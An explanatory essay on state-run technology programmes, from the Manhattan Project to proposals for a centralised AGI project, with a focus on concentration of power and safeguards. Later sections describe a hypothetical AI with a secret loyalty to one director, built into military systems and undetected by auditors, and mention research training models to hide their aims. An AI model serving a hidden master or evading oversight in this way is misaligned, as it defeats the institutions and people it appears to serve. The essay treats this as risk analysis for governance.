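# State-run programmes for strategic technology: concentration of control and the risk of seizure

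## What a state-run technology programme is

A state-run technology programme is a project in which a government makes at least half of the important decisions about developing and using a technology, whoever employs the staff. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Another is the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon. Both began with fear of an enemy, and the Congressional Research Service points out in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) that officials could turn each threat (a German bomb, a Soviet lead in space) into one concrete goal.

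Interest in state-run programmes has returned as private companies try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Comparing a programme to the Manhattan Project could mean that it involves large public spending, secrecy or government ownership of the result, and a country can have any of these without the others.

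### Funding, owning, controlling and regulating

When a government funds research through a university grant, it pays for the work but mostly lets the professor decide which experiments to run.

Owning means holding title to the plant, the patents or the shares. Ownership often brings control, which is the power to decide what people build, who may use it and for what, but a state fund with two per cent of a company's shares owns part of the company without controlling it. The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines an AGI company whose shares have the same claim on profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, so investors could be entitled to most of the profits while holding few of the votes. Conversely, the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders, so the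 government can decide what a factory makes next without owning any of it.

Regulating means setting rules that everyone in a trade must keep. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market but cannot tell the company to look for a different one. Bostrom treats the ownership and control of AGI projects as one half of the governance problem and the rules that governments impose on the sector as the other half, but the two can overlap. In his own sketch, the host government may block products it thinks unsafe, and may even shut down work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards. A regulator who used such powers every month would be making a good share of the important decisions, and at some point "regulated" would stop being the right word. Applying the threshold of "at least half of the important decisions" takes judgement about which decisions matter,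 but the threshold is rightly based on who makes the decisions rather than who employs the staff.

### A scale of state involvement

| Arrangement | Who owns the plant | Who pays | Who decides what to build | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-operated | State | State | State | National Energy Technology Laboratory |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | State | State | State sets the mission, contractor works out how | Los Alamos |
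| Defence contractor | Mostly the company | State, as the buyer | State sets the requirement, company designs to it | Fighter aircraft |
| Subsidised company | Company | Company, with state help | Company, within the conditions of the grant | US chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022 |
| Regulated company | Company | Company | Company, within the rules | Drug makers |

Outsiders tend to misread the second row, government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, which are state-run even though nearly everyone who works in them is a private employee. According to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government defines its needs, funds the work and owns the facilities, while a company or university operates them. The arrangement appeals to the government because it gives access to the management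 skill of industry and universities. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces the model to the wartime atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, where the government owned the site, buildings and equipment and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the bomb plants, kept the model. It reserved a right to full information and to as much supervision as it found necessary, and expected the contractor to use its own initiative within those limits. Jefferson Lab, itself one of these laboratories, notes that all but one of the Department of Energy's laboratories still work this way.

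A defence contractor may have some projects that are state-run and others that are not. For a new fighter, the defence ministry sets the requirement, is the main buyer and can veto exports, so it controls most of the important decisions. But the same firm may also sell airliners, over which the ministry has little influence. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a project is state-run than whether a company is.

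### The Manhattan Project in outline

The Manhattan Project had the narrow purpose of building an atomic bomb before Germany did and in time to use it in the war. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the official history by the Department of Energy's chief historian, starts with President Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein. For over two years, the effort was run mainly by scientists. By May 1942 they had four unproven methods of making the explosive material and none was clearly ahead, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. The Army Corps of Engineers was brought in because this plan required building factories and the work had to be kept secret.

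The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District by an order of August 13, 1942. General Leslie Groves took charge of the whole effort in September, under a small committee of officials, and Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on December 28. From then on, in Gosling's account, scientists played a supporting role in a construction enterprise that the Army ran. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon. The first test came in July 1945 and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over. The National Park Service gives the project's official dates as June 18, 1942 to August 25, 1947.

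The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was roughly fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In the year of peak spending, the project took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal outlays. The 0.4 per cent figure applies only to that year, though people often quote it as if it held for every year. The Service's table note puts the peak in 1946, which looks like a mistake, because monthly figures from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history add up to $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. A reader reproduces those monthly figures under Wellerstein's (2013) article, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

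The article draws on a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, which other official accounts round up to 130,000. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among construction workers at Hanford. The project had made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though this may count some people twice. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before its use. Los Alamos, the best-known site, had a couple of thousand workers at most.

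The report's graphs include the employees of contractors. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. DuPont, a chemical company, reluctantly took on the plutonium plants. Its managers thought it unlikely that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945, and the company was still smarting from charges that it had profiteered in the First World War. It agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, vowed to leave the bomb business afterwards and offered all its patents to the government.

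DuPont therefore owned nothing and earned nothing, but it had a great deal of say over the engineering. It demanded and got full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge. DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt made the final choice of cooling system for the Hanford reactors and of the chemical process for extracting the plutonium, and the Chicago scientists who had built the first reactor complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. The Army kept control of the programme's purpose, timetable and budget. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors of the electromagnetic plant by telling them that its first unit must run by July 1, although the design was still changing. They missed the date by months. According to the Manhattan District's own personnel history, contractors could follow their customary wage policies within limits, but the Under Secretary of War and Groves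 had to authorise any salary above $9,000 a year.

### Five questions, and the case of ARPANET

State programmes differ in so many ways that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

- Who decides? Concentration of control is the degree to which the decisions rest with few people who face few independent checks.
- What is secret, and from whom? The standard device is compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for that worker's own task.
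- Who may invest? Investment openness is the extent to which private persons, companies and foreign states may buy a share in a project and vote on its decisions.
- What happens to rivals? A rival project is another effort to build the same technology, whether at home, in an allied country or in an adversary's. The extreme answer for AI would be a centralised project, an arrangement in which only one project in a country or alliance may train the most advanced models.
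- May the state seize the technology? Seizure is a government's taking of ownership or operation from a private holder without the holder's free consent, with or without compensation. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company or industry to state ownership, can happen by seizure or by agreed purchase. In soft nationalisation the company stays in private hands while the government controls its important decisions through contracts, orders, licences or shares.

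ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, was run very differently from the bomb programme, although the American military paid for both. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, decided in the late 1960s to create the network and chose its first sites. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts company, built the switching computers under contract. But ARPA left much of the design of the protocols, the rules by which the machines exchange data, to a loose group of researchers, many of them graduate students, who sent one another drafts titled "Request for Comments".

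There was almost no secrecy about the technique of cutting messages into small packets that travel separately, and anyone could read the drafts and build on them. Investors could not buy a share in ARPANET itself, but they could fund other networks based on the idea. In 1975 Telenet, a company that Bolt Beranek and Newman had founded, opened a commercial one. Rival groups at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and in France built their own packet networks, and the Americans borrowed from both. The question of seizure never arose, because the government had paid for the equipment from the start and did not try to take back what others had made from the idea.

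The network belonged to the government, and ARPA controlled who could connect to it because ARPA funded it. ARPA did not control packet switching, the technology the network used, because it never tried to.

In *Charting a New Course*, Leader (2023) calls for a government-led AGI programme that combines ARPANET's open, decentralised research with the Manhattan Project's focus and Apollo's public appeal. These qualities are hard to combine. The Manhattan Project moved fast partly because secrecy freed Groves from ordinary politics, while ARPA could be open partly because nobody thought a packet network would be catastrophic in an adversary's hands. Much of the argument is about whether AGI is more like the atomic bomb or the packet network.

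### AGI and the companies building it

The definition of AGI above is based on performance. Bostrom uses a related term, transformative AI, for AGI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. A government will probably care more about these effects than about performance, so it could well want control of a system that still falls short of the best people at some of the tasks in the AGI definition.

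In late 2026, private companies build the most advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Google and Meta can fund this work from their advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on private investors and paying customers. Governments buy from these companies, but Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to be operating a frontier AGI project. In September 2026, Gibbons still described company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the people who decide whether to release a model.

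### How AGI differs from a bomb

The government was the customer for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, whereas new energy technology has to sell on a market. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason to doubt that the two programmes are much of a guide to energy policy. AGI is like energy technology in this respect. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) reach a similar view for a different reason. They argue that the bomb had a single use, while AGI will be a general-purpose technology, so a country gains most by spreading it through the economy. They conclude that Apollo is the better model. They have a point about openness, but Apollo, like the bomb, had one customer and a narrow goal, so a government could learn nothing from it about supplying a product that millions of firms want to use.

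Private investors were not going to pay for Hanford in 1942. The government had to persuade DuPont to build the plant even though it was covering every cost, and without state funding the plant would not have been built. Investors are already paying for AGI, so the state does not have to start the project. The question is whether it should join, direct or take over a project that already exists and has owners. DuPont gave up its patents for a dollar, but an AI company's shareholders would expect much more and could sue for it.

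The most important difference between the atomic bomb and AI is how easily they can be copied, though it is also the difference people most often overstate. Most of the effort behind the bomb went into producing uranium and plutonium. By Gosling's account, Oak Ridge was consuming a seventh of all the electricity produced in the country by the end of the war. Some spies did steal drawings of the bomb, but anyone using them still had to find a way to produce the uranium or plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a thief who copies the file has the product and needs only enough chips to run it.

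Chessen and Martell say that knowledge of AI has spread rapidly and irreversibly since 2017, and that trying to lock it up will probably fail. That seems right about published methods but is much less clear about weights, which a company can guard, and they themselves want the most expensive models protected from theft. Training the next model also takes enormous quantities of data centres, electricity and advanced chips, which give a government something physical to control, much as the enrichment plants did. But the plants had to keep running for every additional bomb, whereas an existing model can be copied at almost no cost.

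Companies also sell the general public access to their models, and Gibbons cites two experts on the nuclear analogy who find nothing comparable in the nuclear world. She worries that people will use released models maliciously, for example to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Controls on the use of AGI would have to cover everyone with an account, whereas in the United States the president alone decides on the use of nuclear weapons.

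## Who decides inside a state programme

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons goes back to how Franklin Roosevelt ran the atomic bomb project. On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt that British scientists believed a bomb could work. Roosevelt told him to press on with the research and confined discussion of policy to six people: himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant. The group did not include the secretary of state, the secretary of the navy, or any member of Congress.

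### From Roosevelt to Groves

After the Army took over in 1942, a Military Policy Committee stood between these six and General Groves. Bush chaired it, and an Army general and an admiral served with him. The committee seldom overruled Groves, who gathered powers that a government would normally spread across several departments. By the spring of 1945 he had his own counter-intelligence force, a large say in the mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for German work on a bomb, and oversight of the committee that picked Japanese target cities.

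It is risky to let the builders of a weapon also judge how close the enemy is to building one, because a close race justifies their budget and haste. By the end of 1944, the American intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued at full speed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes that a body strictly separate from the people building AGI should track adversaries.

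Stimson did overrule Groves on one large matter. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto and had meant to take the target list to Marshall. The city was spared because Stimson insisted on seeing the list and had the rank to remove Kyoto from it. Groves tried several times to put the city back, but Stimson held out.

### What Congress and Truman knew

Congress funded the atomic bomb largely without knowing it. Roosevelt first used money he could spend at his own discretion, and the War Department later hid the project in its budget under titles such as "Expediting Production". By February 1944 the sums had grown too large to hide from the people who managed the budget, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives. Stimson told four senators in June. The leaders got the money approved without debate, and most of the 531 members first heard of the project when the White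 House announced the attack on Hiroshima. No committee had been able to ask why the cost so far exceeded the original estimate.

In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator heading a committee that investigated waste in war production, tried to find out what the enormous plant being built at Hanford was for. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephoned him and said that he himself was one of two or three men in the world who knew. Truman answered that this was all he needed to hear. There were good reasons for secrecy in the middle of a war, but it meant that oversight depended on a senator's trust in Stimson's character.

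Truman became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt told him nothing of substance about the atomic bomb project. Stimson mentioned a new explosive on April 12, the evening Roosevelt died, but he and Groves did not brief Truman properly until April 25. By then the factories were running and the first meeting on targets was two days away. Groves later described Truman's part in the decision to use the bomb as non-interference, because Truman chose not to upset existing plans. Truman had full legal authority over the project but little practical room to use it. A president who took office a few months before a government project completed AGI could easily be in the same position.

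### How the project handled dissent

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the president on atomic policy. Hastings-Woodhouse treats it as a precedent for civilian oversight of a strategic programme, but not one to copy. A scientific panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. She adds that officials created the panel partly to appease colleagues who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union.

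Many of the worried scientists worked at the project's Chicago laboratory. In June a group there under the physicist James Franck wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race much harder to prevent. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, and there is little sign that Stimson or Truman read it. On June 16 the four physicists on the panel reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

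Leo Szilard had helped write Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It reached Groves's office on July 25 and Stimson's on August 1, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Truman never saw it, and the Army then classified it.

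Even with a fair hearing, the dissenters might well have changed nothing. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, only 13 per cent wanted no military use of the bomb. The largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. But nobody had a duty to answer the dissenters, and they officially had to go through the general they disagreed with to reach the president.

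### Civilian control and the president's authority

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill for a part-time atomic commission on which serving officers could sit. Many veterans of the project saw this as a way for the Army to keep control and lobbied hard against it. Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission. It became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after a long fight in which the military won a liaison committee.

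While civilians took over making and storing the bombs, the power to use them became concentrated in the president. Under the order Groves drafted for the attacks on Japan, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so nobody asked Truman again before Nagasaki. On August 10 he ruled that no more could be dropped without his express order. In 1948 he turned down a military request for custody of the weapons, and a policy paper that September left the decision on their use to the president.

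Truman meant the rule to restrain his generals, and it does that well, although Eisenhower and some of his successors let commanders use nuclear weapons without the president's approval in certain emergencies. The rule does not restrain the president, since no law requires him to get anyone's consent to a nuclear strike. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

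### The Soviet project under Beria

The Soviet chain of command was even shorter. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a Special Committee that could draw on the resources of any ministry. Under him, Boris Vannikov managed the plants and the physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science. Beria supplied prison labour for the mines and building sites and informers for the laboratories. He also supplied the designs that spies had taken from Los Alamos, which he could use to check what his own scientists told him.

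A scientist who objected needed to be famous enough to write to Stalin. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee, wrote to him in late 1945, asking to resign and complaining that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Stalin let him resign, but Kapitsa lost his institute the following year and had to continue his research at his country house.

The two projects look similar from the inside. Each had a tiny committee and one hard-driving boss, and the legislature knew almost nothing about the work. They differed much more in how outsiders could take control. Congress could take the bomb away from the American army by passing a law, whereas the Soviet leaders had to arrest Beria, which they did with the help of army officers in June 1953, three months after Stalin's death. They then accused him of having approved preparations for the first hydrogen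 bomb test without telling them. They had strong reasons to discredit him, but the charge is believable given how the project worked.

Beria ran the Soviet atomic bomb programme, but this did not save him, because a bomb is useless against officers with pistols in a Kremlin meeting room. AGI might help its owner in that situation by warning of the plot, identifying the plotters, or directing the guards.

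### Whether one AGI project would concentrate power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. In this rough note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having several Western projects with having one centralised project. They have limited confidence in their conclusions, but their best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They expect this to happen in three ways: the project would have no competitors, outsiders would get less access to advanced AI, and the project would grow closer to the government.

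A single project would hold the chips, staff and money that several companies now divide. It would no longer have to compete with other developers on safety or prove that its systems serve their users rather than their developer. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

The claim about resources follows almost by simple addition, provided that the government merges the companies rather than closing some of them. The claim about constraints depends on how well rivals police one another now. They have a motive to do so, but one company can rarely inspect another's unreleased models, and all of them share an interest in light regulation. Still, merging the AI companies would reduce the supply of independent experts, since an engineer with a security clearance cannot publish a critique of the employer's model. Something similar happened in 1944, when nearly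 every American who could have judged the physics of Groves's project worked for him or for one of his contractors.

**Less outside access.** Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people, at lower prices. Forethought argues that a single project would lack this incentive, so everyone else's capabilities would fall further behind the project's. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But access would then depend on government policy, which is easier to reverse than a company's need for sales.

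The Global Positioning System supports both parts of that argument. The US military built it and lets anyone use the signal for free, which shows that a state monopoly can serve the public. But until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own, and civilian users had no other American supplier.

Companies also withhold capabilities from the public. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden, points out that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and predicts that they will not release the strongest hacking and military capabilities. A single project would therefore change public access most for ordinary services. The public would probably have no access to the most dangerous capabilities under either arrangement, so the difference there would be in how many separate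 groups had access.

Forethought expects the government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are. But the government's attention is limited, and there is only one president, so it can involve itself more deeply in one project than in five. A single project would gain non-AI resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

The Manhattan Project fits this only in part. It drew on the Army's money, police powers and first claim on scarce materials, but Roosevelt gave it little of his time, and it was close to Stimson's War Department but almost completely removed from Congress. "The government" is too broad a category here, because a project that answers only to the White House concentrates power far more than one that must also satisfy Congress and the courts. The Forethought note would be stronger if it separated these cases.

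### Would power concentrate anyway?

How much a merger would add to the concentration of power depends on how concentrated power would be without it. Forethought agrees that if one company is going to end up with a monopoly, the government may as well step in early and design it properly, but doubts that a single project is inevitable.

One argument that a single project is inevitable is based on cost. If training AGI costs *C* and the whole market brings in revenue *R*, two projects that split the market equally can both cover their costs as long as *R* is greater than 2*C*. Forethought uses this to argue that rising costs will reduce the number of projects without necessarily reducing it to one, and adds that antitrust law works against monopoly. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that *R* stays the same when a second seller enters the market. Competing sellers cut their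 prices, and revenue must still exceed 2*C* after those cuts. Forethought is more pessimistic in its later report on coups, where it likens frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry with huge fixed costs in which serving one more customer is cheap, and expects the number of leading projects to shrink.

Another argument is that the leading project will use AI to improve its own AI and pull so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Forethought takes this seriously and suggests ways the government could prevent it. It could impose outside oversight, require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These measures could work, but only if the government can force the world's most powerful company to help its competitors. A government that can do that could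 probably also restrain a centralised project, so the measures are a weaker argument against centralising than they seem.

Nor does heavy government involvement have to end in a merger, since defence ministries have long worked with several contractors at once.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that the dangers of misuse are real but warns that, in the name of safety, a handful of companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. That is a good reason not to treat the present arrangement as a free market with many players. A merger could still do harm, because a researcher turned away by one company can now try another, and a handful of companies can disagree in public.

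Some people accept that a single project would concentrate power but still favour it, because every extra project is another chance to build a system that escapes human control. If each project carried an independent 5 per cent risk of this, three projects would together carry a risk of about 14 per cent. The risks would not be independent, however, because the companies use similar methods and one that found a reliable way to control its systems could share it. The argument is strongest if a single uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe whatever other systems do. If well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, having several projects might be safer.

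Forethought concludes that whether a centralised project is good or bad matters more than whether there is one project or several. This seems right, and it means that a lot depends on whether anyone can build a project that stays within its rules.

### Staff who cannot refuse

Earlier state programmes needed very many people, as did anyone who wanted to misuse what those programmes made. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, the commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. According to Forethought, this dependence on people's cooperation is the main reason established democracies rarely see military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Civil servants provide a less visible check when they delay work, leak information or resign.

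AI that can do these jobs would remove that dependence. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey the leader alone, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. The leader could later replace even the allies who had helped.

Two further dangers are harder to see from outside. An AI system with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Exclusive access means that a few people can use capabilities, for instance in strategy or hacking, that nobody else can match. Forethought uses an invented government project in 2030 to illustrate how the two combine. The project's director gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has it build the same hidden loyalty into every later system, including those the military buys. Outside testers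 do not detect the loyalty, because no other organisation understands the technology as well as the project does.

A single project makes this scenario more plausible. If there were several developers of similar strength, one company's systems could help check another's. A single project would have to audit itself, perhaps using AI systems that already had the hidden loyalty, and the armed forces would have no other supplier if the project turned out to be compromised.

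The scenario depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields and is widely used in government or the military. Researchers have shown that they can train a model to hide its aims, but Forethought concedes that the deception they demonstrated was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods may improve as quickly as deception does. Forethought's report argues about where the technology could lead and does not claim that any of this has been observed.

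The contrast with earlier programmes also needs some qualification, because people can refuse to take part only if they know what they are taking part in, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist generally known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, and his departure had no effect on the project. The coups report is about leaders who turn weapons on fellow citizens, and refusal has been a much better check on them than on laboratories that build weapons.

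Designers could restore a version of this check by training AI to refuse unlawful orders, and a system that reliably obeyed the law might be harder to coerce than a frightened lieutenant. But in a constitutional crisis the two sides disagree about what the law is, and Forethought doubts that commanders will want weapons to make that judgement. Whoever controls the training would also control when the system refuses.

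### Safeguards and what would enforce them

In the Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power. They had not seen a plan that seemed anywhere near robust enough.

The most familiar proposal is separation of powers. Forethought's coups report recommends that no official be able to take major decisions alone, that different human teams control different stages of development, and that courts, congressional committees and ideally allied governments oversee the programme. Members of all major parties would learn what the systems can do. This would correct the worst feature of the Manhattan Project, in which a few party leaders vouched for something their colleagues could not examine.

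Congress would enforce such rules mainly by threatening to withhold funding. That is a real threat to a project that only spends money, but one that sold AI services to the whole economy might not need an appropriation. Forethought compares this to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to become less accountable to their citizens. Congress could require that all the revenue go to the Treasury, and it would be wise to do so before the project earned any. Courts are slower, and they need someone with standing to sue and evidence to bring, both of which are scarce when a project is secret.

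#### A body that only trains models

Another way to limit the project is to give it less to do. Forethought sketches a centralised project that is allowed only to pre-train models, which is the first and most expensive stage of building them, and to test the results for safety. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell the services. The project would have no products that could earn it large profits and no business that lobbies politicians.

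This design has an enforcement advantage over the others because it creates rich, well-informed companies with capable models of their own and a direct interest in complaining if the project stops sharing. But the project would see every new model first and would need to run powerful systems internally to test them. It could keep the better version of a model and hand over a weakened one. The companies would struggle to prove this unless independent auditors had access to the project's computers and could compare the two versions. The companies might also avoid complaining publicly because they would depend on the project for their next model.

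#### A board, a dissent channel and a right to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed internal design. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make a centralised project safer. Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board binding power over each large training run and each new internal use of a model. To pass a checkpoint, the project would have to show the board evidence that the next step was safe and win a supermajority of its votes.

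One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for an AGI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. She wants an AGI board that the project could not overrule, which would give it much more power than the safety board has or the Interim Committee had.

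Her dissent channel would have given Szilard a process in which leaders had to deal with his concern. She calls this a resolution process and distinguishes it from a reporting channel, which only informs leaders of a concern. Her example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection and the employee can appeal. In an AGI project, a representative could speak for the dissenter to keep the name secret. She admits that nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower law protects people who use such channels.

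Any worried member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once through a designated colleague, much as any Toyota line worker can halt production. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could order a halt without anyone else's approval.

These rules are good for preventing accidents but much weaker against a deliberate grab for power, and Hastings-Woodhouse says that concentration of power is outside the scope of her paper. She limits the board to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to others, partly so that the board does not become too powerful itself. But the board could approve in good faith a system that does exactly what a would-be dictator tells it, because such a system is under control in the technical sense.

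The board would also be only as independent as the president allowed. In one night in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments from within. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the other body on which Hastings-Woodhouse models her board. A law protecting board members from dismissal would help if the courts upheld it and acted quickly.

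People can use a right to stop a training run only if they are close enough to the work to notice a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI did research thirty times as fast, humans might have to spend thirty times as many hours checking it, so she would put a hard limit on the speed-up. That limit would protect the human check on power as well as safety, but it is also the rule a project's leaders would be most tempted to drop when they believed a rival was close.

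#### What might still work late

In the coups report, Forethought gives several reasons why a powerful leader might fail to remove the safeguards. Some would be hard for one party to remove alone, such as terms of service that bind a government when it buys AI from a company. Removing other safeguards would harm the interests of other powerful people, who could resist together. Many potential usurpers would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance, so even a modest obstacle could deter them.

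The point about opportunists is persuasive and applies to any project. The point about contracts is much weaker if the project is state-run, because the government would be on both sides of the bargain. A coalition of other powerful people needs some power that the project cannot take away. This favours safeguards that give outsiders capabilities early over those that require the project to keep asking for permission. If Congress, the courts and several companies already run models nearly as good as the project's, a new director cannot reverse that with an internal order. Getting the models back would require a visible campaign. However, each extra copy is also another that a foreign spy could steal.

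Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project to prepare for a coup by its own members, and suggests that the response may have to include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. For that plan to work, someone outside the conspiracy must be able to cut the power to the data centres, and the soldiers sent to do it must not depend on the project's AI for their orders, communications or weapons.

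## Secrecy and what it protects

People outside a project can restrain it only if they know something about it, but whatever they know may also reach an adversary. The Manhattan Project's secrecy was more effective against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Most of Congress first heard of the bomb after Hiroshima, whereas Stalin knew of the project long before Truman did, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a report to Beria that the Americans would test a plutonium device on July 10, 1945, six days before the actual date. Stalin apparently saw the report just before he met Truman at Potsdam.

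A government can hide that a programme exists, how it works, or what it has found. The United States founded the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and did not admit that it existed until 1992. After Hiroshima the public knew that the bomb project existed, and within a week the Army published the Smyth Report, a long account of the project's physics and organisation that left out how to build the weapon. It is well known that codebreakers work on foreign ciphers, but they hide which ones they can read.

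It also matters who is kept from knowing. A state can hide a weapon's design from an adversary without weakening oversight by a legislature that knows the weapon's cost and purpose. Hiding the whole programme does weaken that oversight, because legislatures vote on budgets in public and an open vote on the programme's funding would reveal it.

### Compartmentalisation and the Los Alamos exception

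General Groves regarded compartmentalisation as the heart of the bomb project's security and thought it also kept scientists on their assigned tasks. Most of the operators who watched dials at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium.

This secrecy often kept people with a problem from finding those who could solve it. The physicist Philip Abelson was developing a simple way to enrich uranium for the Navy, which Roosevelt had kept out of the Army's project. Groves knew of the work from 1942 but thought it was useless as a complete process. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, did not learn how far Abelson had got until the spring of 1944. He saw that the method could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants, and Groves ordered a factory that June. Groves later agreed that overlooking this had been a blunder. Szilard claimed that compartmentalisation had delayed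 the bomb by more than a year, but he loathed Groves and there is no way to test the figure.

Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. Late in the war Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to inspect Oak Ridge, where he found workers storing enriched uranium in solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had not wanted them to know what the material was for. Richard Feynman, who went there to fix the problem, had to insist that the plant could not be safe unless its staff understood the danger.

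At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists throughout the laboratory talk to one another, and they held a weekly colloquium. In exchange, Groves isolated them on a mesa in New Mexico, where the Army read their mail and listened to their telephone calls. The physicist Edward Condon still found the security too restrictive and resigned as associate director after six weeks.

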